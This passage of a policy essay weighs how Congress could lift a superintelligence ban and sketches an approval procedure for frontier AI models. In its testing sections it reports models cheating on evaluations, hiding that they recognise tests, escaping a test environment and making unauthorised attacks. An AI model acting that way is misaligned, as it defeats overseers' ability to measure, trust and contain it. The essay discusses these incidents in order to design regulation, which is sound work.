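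| Future of Life Institute, September and October, 2,000 US adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe, or for never; 5% for fast development |

The two YouGov results came from the same people on the same days and differ by 27 points. The lower figure is for the proposal closest to the Statement.

The institute's 64% combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superintelligence. If scientists declared it safe, only the first group might accept it. The figure therefore shows considerable support for a prohibition but reveals little about whether the public would ever support lifting it. None of the questions in the table asked people to approve anything. To measure approval, pollsters would have to ask whether people accept a particular kind of system, under stated rules and at a stated level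 of risk.

The law must also specify how to measure the public's answer. A poll is cheap and representative, but respondents may have given the matter little thought. A referendum gives both sides time to campaign, but the United States has never held a national one and the Constitution doesn't provide for it. A vote in Congress has clear legal force and comes from people whom voters can remove, but many other issues may matter more to their re-election.

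A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts and then vote. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. A later assembly recommended removing the constitution's language on women's role in the home. In March 2024 voters rejected the government's two resulting amendments, with 68% and 74% voting no, partly because many disliked the government's wording, which differed from the assembly's. An assembly can show what people think after learning about a subject, but its vote can't replace the approval of the wider public.

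The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose 45% of adults say yes to a proposal, 30% say no and 25% don't know. Support is 45% of all adults but 60% of those with an opinion, so whether the proposal has a majority depends on whether the law counts the undecided. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on having its own assembly, 51.6% of voters said yes, but Parliament had required support from 40% of the whole electorate. Because many people stayed at home, the yes vote came to only 33% of the electorate, and the assembly never met.

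Scots voted again in 1997, and 74% supported a Scottish parliament. Finland's Parliament likewise approved a reactor nine years after rejecting one. Asking again is reasonable if opinion or the facts have changed, but a law that allows it at any time favours whoever is willing to keep asking. For example, suppose the threshold is 60% in a poll of 1,000 adults and true support is 58%. One poll has about a 10% chance of reaching 60% through sampling error. If developers can commission ten polls, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Opponents could do the same if a single unfavourable poll could cancel an approval.

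For these reasons the law should also name someone independent to run the measurement and certify the result, and set a date for it. A legislature could answer all six questions in half a page. This is one version:

| What the law must state | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| The question | May the AI authority approve systems up to a stated level of capability, under its published safety rules? |
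| The measure | A joint resolution of Congress, after a citizens' assembly has reported |
| The threshold | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature |
| The date | Within 90 days of the assembly's report, with limited debate; if there is no vote, the prohibition stays |
| Who certifies | An independent statistics office for the choice of assembly members; the clerks of each chamber for the vote |
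| When to ask again | After two years, or sooner if the authority finds important new evidence |

Someone who wants *strong* buy-in might prefer a threshold of 60% or two-thirds. Congress could write that into the law, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement by an ordinary majority. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent this.

### How the Sanders ban could be lifted

The bill closest to the Statement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, leaves out both of the Statement's conditions for lifting a prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the ban as permanent, and the Sanders and Casar summary lists no scientific finding or public vote that would end it. As Landes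 points out, Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

That would normally take a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature. One could fairly call this demanding test a measure of public buy-in. But nobody would have to start the process, so Congress might never vote even if scientists reached a consensus and public opinion swung in favour of superintelligence.

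Sanders has proposed a ban with an end condition before. In March he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), under which the moratorium would last until Congress enacted legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". That condition is about as hard to apply as "strong public buy-in", because people would disagree over whether a given law met it.

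The September bill's separate pause on advanced AI would end once the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Until it ends, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already out, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

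Developers would therefore badly want the department to open, much as the hazardous-waste hammer made industry want the EPA to finish its standards. But the summary sets no opening date, so a president who left posts empty, or senators who refused to confirm the secretary, could prolong the pause without a vote to extend it.

Officials could also weaken the permanent ban without lifting it, because someone has to decide which systems count as superintelligence. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release introducing the bill, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system that equalled people at nearly everything would meet the first definition but not the second.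 It might still be illegal under a separate test for systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, but that capability is even harder to judge. The Secretary would also adjust the computing threshold each year, and raising it would exempt more models from the approval requirement.

The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, wants her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day, The Standard reports. The polls in the table suggest that much of the public might agree with her,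 but Congress has not voted on the bill, so whether the public appears to support it depends on whether support is measured by polls or by votes in Congress.

In 2005 nearly 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The expiry date has made Parliament return to the question every few years. So far it has extended the moratorium each time, without asking the voters again.

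### Consenting to something nobody can describe

Finnish legislators in 2002 had decades of experience with reactors. An American who voted on superintelligence today would be voting on systems that don't exist, with abilities that even their developers can't predict. That vote could hardly count as informed consent. A permanent ban would also settle the matter before anyone can describe the technology, but a mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken approval.

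One reply is to ask the public again each time AI reaches a new level of capability. The public would consent only to systems up to a certain level, and developers would have to stop there until the next vote. Finland did something similar after its Parliament approved reactors for two companies in 2010. One of them, Fennovoima, later chose a Russian reactor that its application had not covered, so it had to go back to Parliament, which approved the change by 115 to 74 in 2014. The second vote worked because the change of reactor and supplier was obvious to anyone.

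It is much harder to tell when an AI model has reached a new level. METR's time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could yet confidently apply a law that set a level at one month of human work. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount.

The levels also have to be far enough apart for people to vote on them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a vote at every doubling would mean three votes a year. A vote at every eightfold increase would mean about one a year, which a legislature could manage, but each vote would then cover a much larger and less predictable increase in capability.

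Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so a public vote before training has to rely on a forecast. By the time of a vote before release, the company may have been using the model internally for months, and somebody may have stolen it. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders bill would require authorization to develop an advanced model and further approval before deployment, which would at least give officials a second look. Holding a public vote at both stages would be too slow if every model needed one, but it could be feasible for the few that cross a threshold.

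Voters could instead decide which outcomes they will accept, and the AI authority would judge whether each model stayed within those limits. Voters don't need to understand how a model works to say whether they want systems that people can't switch off, or how large a risk of mass death would be too large whatever the benefits. By-right housing works the same way, since residents set a height limit without seeing the drawings for every building.

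That judgment would be far more uncertain than measuring a building, so voters would have to trust the authority heavily. They also couldn't set limits on a danger that nobody had thought of. The authority would need a duty to ask them again when it found such a danger. The permitting bill's test of "substantial new circumstances or information" would be a reasonable trigger if outside researchers, the authority and the developers could all invoke it.

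## The devices combined in one AI approval procedure

The table shows an illustrative procedure that no government has proposed, and the numbers of days are open to argument. It assumes that Congress has created a single AI authority and a developer needs the authority's approval before offering a new frontier model to the public.

| Step | When | Who is responsible | If they are late |
|---|---|---|---|
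| Filing | Day 0 | The developer | The model stays unreleased |
| Completeness check | Days 1–10 | The authority's staff | The application counts as complete |
| Testing | Days 11–80 | The authority's testing centre | The authority decides on the results it has |
| Public comment | Days 41–70 | The authority publishes interim results and anyone may respond | Late comments do not delay the decision |
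| Decision | By day 90 | The head of the authority | The case passes to a review panel |
| Escalation | Days 91–120 | Three outside experts | The application counts as refused |
| Time to sue | 30 days after the decision | The developer or objectors | The decision is final |
| Court ruling | 60 days after that | One federal appeals court | A refusal stands; an approved model may go on general release, but its weights stay private |

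The authority can send the developer one list of missing items, and the clock stops only until the developer supplies them. Testing gets 70 days because a tester of GPT-4 recalled that some of the model's dangerous capabilities took two months to surface. The public comments during testing, once the authority has published interim results for people to respond to.

The authority publishes in advance the level of danger at which it refuses a model, and it must approve any model below that level. It keeps the test questions secret. The developer bears the burden of proof, so if the tests are inconclusive, the authority refuses the model or limits who may use it.

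The three outside experts come from a standing pool of 15 and receive the file on day 70, so they have time to read it before they start work on day 91. Three other members of the pool hear appeals, on the same timetable as the court, from objectors who can't show the personal injury that a federal court requires and from developers who lost because everyone stayed silent.

An approved model can go to a limited group of customers immediately, but general release waits until the time to sue has passed or the court has ruled. General release can therefore begin by day 120 if nobody sues, by day 180 if somebody does, and by day 210 if the case also went to the panel. The court's 60-day deadline is ambitious. The TikTok case took about eight months in two courts, and Congress has no good way to punish a late judge, so the table also includes a rule for late rulings.

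### Differences from a building permit

A city building department handles many similar applications, checks them against a code that changes slowly, and can inspect the site itself. A mistake mostly harms the people in the building or next door.

An AI authority might receive 15 applications a year from about five developers. It could give each application a dedicated team, but it would have few past cases to learn from and would deal repeatedly with the same powerful companies.

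The applicant also holds most of the evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on OpenAI for access to the model, its unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It also says the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. A permit law could fix this by giving the authority a right to the evidence and requiring it to publish its reasons.

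Harm from a model can also cross borders or be permanent, so the final default here is refusal, even though default approval is often reasonable for housing permits.

### How far the tests can settle a case

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different estimates. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

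| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The 95% confidence interval for the middle one ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right, but an authority that had to defend an approval or a refusal in court would want firmer evidence.

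Part of the problem is that the tasks are too short for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR has to build much longer ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

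Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run into similar problems. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a developer and a regulator could both test a model honestly and still disagree about what it can do. Its estimates of progress have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Two new models then exceeded both trends, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

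Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this could undermine the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. Better test design helps. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models could reliably tell apart from real use, though it still lists evaluation awareness and the limited range of scenarios as limitations.

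METR's most serious warning is that future models may misbehave less often in tests either because they are safer or because they have learned to avoid detection. METR says the explanation would be "impossible to validate" through traditional testing before release, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A longer deadline would not give them that access. The authority would need a right to inspect how the developer monitors its models, and a rule for cases where the answer is still unclear at the deadline.

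### Three applications

**A cheaper model.** A developer applies to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the authority approved last year. The staff confirm on day 6 that the application is complete. By day 45 the testing centre has found that the model is well below the published danger level, even with its safeguards removed and plenty of computing power. Comments close on day 70, and the authority approves the model on day 74. Nobody sues, so general release begins on day 104.

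The authority decides this case by comparing the model's test results with the published danger level. An objector who dislikes AI in general has no ground for stopping the model, just as a neighbour can't stop a by-right apartment block that meets the height limit. If the tests had put the model just as clearly above the level, the authority would have refused it on the same day under the same rule.

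**An agent that works alone for days.** Suppose the authority's rules bar the general release of any agent with a time horizon above 40 hours unless the developer proves that its controls work. The testing centre's results resemble METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, in that one method puts the agent's time horizon far below 40 hours and two put it above. The head of the authority hopes that another round of tests will settle the matter and lets day 90 pass without a decision.

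The case goes to the panel. On day 112, two of its three members find that the developer has proved neither that the agent is below the limit nor that its controls work. They refuse general release but allow 50 vetted companies to use the agent for six months, with records of the agent's activity going to the authority. The developer sues, and by day 202 the court upholds the decision because the panel followed the law and gave its reasons. The developer can apply again with the six months of records.

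The outcome in this case depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the authority had to prove danger, the same test results would have led to general release. The deadline only ensured that the burden-of-proof rule was applied by day 120.

American drug regulators once faced a similar case without such a rule. From 1938 the FDA had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, so that the 60 days never ran out. Under the illustrative procedure she could not have kept asking, but she could have refused the drug because the company had not shown that it was safe.

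**A danger found after approval.** The authority approves a general-purpose model on day 85, and the model goes on general release on day 115. On day 235, security researchers show that new software lets the model break into hospital networks without human help.

The deadline to sue passed long ago, so a separate rule on new evidence applies. Anyone may bring new evidence to the authority, which has five days to respond and can suspend a model at once for up to 45 days. It suspends this model on day 238. The developer builds a filter, the testing centre confirms that it blocks the attack, and the authority allows the model back on day 275. If the authority had not decided by day 283, the panel would have had 15 days to decide, with the suspension still in force. If the panel had also missed its deadline, the authority's approval would have lapsed.

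The outcome would be much worse if the developer had published the weights. The authority could order it to stop distributing them and could warn hospitals, but copies would remain in use. Even suspending a model on the developer's own servers would help only for a limited time. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability discovered four months after release might be available in an open model within three months of the discovery. The gap describes overall performance, so a particular skill could spread sooner or later.

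Late discoveries of this kind already happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether models go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On 28 September, after the release had begun, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The scenarios differed, so both results can be accurate. An authority that had relied on the developer's test alone would have approved the model before learning about the problem.

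### Combinations that fail and combinations that work

Changing one rule in the procedure can change what the whole produces.

| At the deadline | Who can challenge the result | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Anyone | The application can stay open for years |
| Approval | Nobody | The authority approves whatever it cannot examine |
| Approval | Developers and the public | Courts cancel some bad approvals, but after release and with no written reasons to review |
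| Refusal | Nobody | The authority can veto a model by doing nothing |
| Refusal | The developer, in a court that can only order a decision | The same veto, with a court case added |
| Refusal | The developer, before a panel that can approve the model; the public can challenge approvals | Somebody decides on the merits |
| Escalation, then refusal | Developers only | Decisions arrive on time, but wrong approvals stand |
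| Escalation, then refusal | Both sides, with no time limit on the court and no release in the meantime | Opponents can veto a model by suing |
| Escalation, then refusal | Both sides, within short time limits | Decisions arrive on time, and either kind of error can be corrected |

Two of these combinations avoid both approval without examination and a veto by inaction. One is default refusal with an appeal to a panel that can itself approve the model. The other is escalation followed by refusal, with short time limits for lawsuits from both sides.

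Default refusal with an appeal is simpler and cheaper, because the panel hears only cases that a developer still cares about. But nobody outside the authority looks at the file until the developer has been refused, and some developers would rather negotiate quietly with the authority than appeal. Under escalation, the file goes to the panel automatically. Officials could still use the panel to avoid hard cases, but publishing how many cases each official leaves to the panel would discourage this a little.

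Neither combination improves the evidence, so either could still release a dangerous model on time.

### Permission in stages

The authority can limit the damage from bad evidence by giving permission in steps. A developer would need separate permissions for training a model, using it inside the company, limited release and general release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and other work on release decisions treat gradual, gated and hosted release as separate options for different levels of risk.

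*Certified Safe* sets out a detailed approval procedure based on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Before training, the developer would submit its plans, a forecast of the model's capabilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would later verify the results and issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model and what the developer must keep doing afterwards. Evaluations during training can also reveal a threat early, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

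A wrong approval costs less at an early stage, so the authority can give it on thinner evidence.

| Permission | How the authority can reverse it | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Order the developer to stop | Thieves may already have copied the weights |
| Internal use | Order the developer to switch the model off | The authority may not know about the use, or the model may get out |
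| Limited release | End the customers' access | A few careful customers may never trigger the problem |
| General release on the developer's servers | Suspend the model | Businesses that depend on it will resist |
| Published weights | It cannot | Anyone may keep and alter a copy |

The procedure fails most clearly for published weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts them with hosted models, which an operator can monitor, slow down, correct or withdraw. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and combine it with other models. The original evaluation does not cover these versions, and nobody reports back to the developer. Permission to publish weights should therefore come last and require the strongest evidence.

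Harm can also happen before release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, using two models, one of them an unreleased prototype. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. AISI, a government tester, has reported that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations. A permit that covered only release would have come too late in all these cases, and an AI authority would need strict security for its own testing centre.

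Another weakness of stages is that each approval makes the next refusal harder. By the time of general release, the developer has paid for the training and found customers for the model. Conditions attached to an early approval can also go unmet. One study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. An AI law could make each permission expire unless the developer delivers the promised evidence. If the developer delivers it on time, the permission could continue until the authority rules, so that officials couldn't end it by inaction.

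Four full reviews of 90 days each would take almost a year, long enough for AI's time horizon to double about three times at the four-month rate. The early stages would have to be much shorter, perhaps 15 days each, and could overlap with the developer's own work.

### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

The figure on drug studies comes from *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether this kind of regulation fits AI. Daniel Carpenter also led the research that linked FDA deadlines to later safety problems. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argue that the two strengthen each other. Companies test thoroughly because they need approval, and the regulator can insist on particular tests because it can refuse approval. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because most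 of their future profit depends on products it has yet to approve.

This works for drugs for several reasons. A drug is a fixed molecule made by a known company. Regulators know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often they happen. It is also difficult to develop and sell a new medicine in secret.

Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well. Users and other companies can change a model's behaviour by retraining it or giving it new tools, so it is unclear when an approved model becomes a new one. Nobody can assign a reliable probability to many of the worst outcomes, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, but did not test for a steep enough fall in house prices. A developer could also train a model secretly or in a country with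 weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe, but they insist that theirs is not "an impossibility result." Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Under the original 1906 law, the government could act only after a drug was on sale, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Countries may also converge on strict rules instead of competing to weaken them, as Europe did when it moved towards the American standard for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly is risky because the worst harm may come first.

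Two years later, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol supported that worry about measurement. Enforcement looks easier than measurement, at least within the United States, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and training takes so much computing power that a regulator might detect it.

Supporters of an approval requirement think that the evidence will follow once companies need it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. By this argument, a government that waits for good tests before it requires approval could wait forever. The argument has some merit, but AI developers and outside groups already test the leading models extensively, and METR still failed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol because the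 model cheated and the tasks were too short. A legal requirement would bring testers more money and access, but it wouldn't guarantee that they could solve these problems.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even if the First Amendment protects AI models as speech, the procedural safeguards in an approval system would give developers enough protection. This argument depends on the quality of the safeguards, so it would be weak for a system of silent refusals without appeal.

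In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that models might go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, played down his comments inside the administration. The June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

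Some opponents of an FDA for AI have since concluded that the informal system is worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed for fast-moving technology. But he thinks an approval system created by Congress would at least have to include public reasons and a right to appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the June export controls lifted, and according to Londoño the government had justified them with verbal evidence and no expert report. He wants a statutory process limited to significant risks. The Center for American Progress, which is much friendlier to regulation, also wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, so the two disagree less about procedure than about how much to regulate.

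The FDA has not settled how to approve generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, but apparently none that use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible approach, inspired by how doctors train and qualify, that would test a device's competence before it reaches patients and monitor it afterwards. The FDA also asked, in a question quoted by DHInsights, whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring. Staged permission makes the same trade-off, which depends on being able to withdraw the product.

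### Enough people to meet the deadlines

The illustrative timetable would fail without enough testing staff. Suppose five developers each file three applications a year, and each application takes a testing team 70 days. The 15 applications would need 1,050 team-days. Three teams working every day of the year would supply 1,095, which is just enough if the applications arrive evenly spaced.

If the authority then loses a quarter of its testers, it can fully test only 11 or 12 applications a year. The other three or four reach day 90 with unfinished tests. Under default approval, those models would be released before anyone had properly examined them. Under the illustrative procedure, more cases would go to the panel and more would be refused. A president or Congress could therefore change the results by changing the budget, without amending the approval law.

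A cut of that size is realistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* reports that federal permitting jobs have fallen by 20–30% since early 2025. The losses include people who analyse data, interpret regulations and manage complex projects. They were not part of a plan to replace staff with software or simpler rules, and Congress has given the remaining staff tighter deadlines. The federation proposes a corps of specialists the government could send to overloaded agencies. This would suit an AI authority whose applications arrived in bunches, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies can pay them far more.

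The American offices that would test AI models are also in a weak position. Lau and colleagues report that the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, left in July after three months. The day after Trump signed the June order, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had gutted government security teams.

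Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI authority would need far fewer people to review 15 applications a year, but it would also have to monitor released models, respond to new evidence and keep rebuilding its tests.

Developers could pay for this through application fees, as drug companies do. A fee of $10 million per application would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model and would raise $150 million a year. The Trump administration has considered an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. That body oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the firms it regulates. Such funding protects a regulator from budget cuts but makes it depend on the industry. Congress could reduce that dependence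 by fixing the fee in law and charging it whether or not the authority approves the model.
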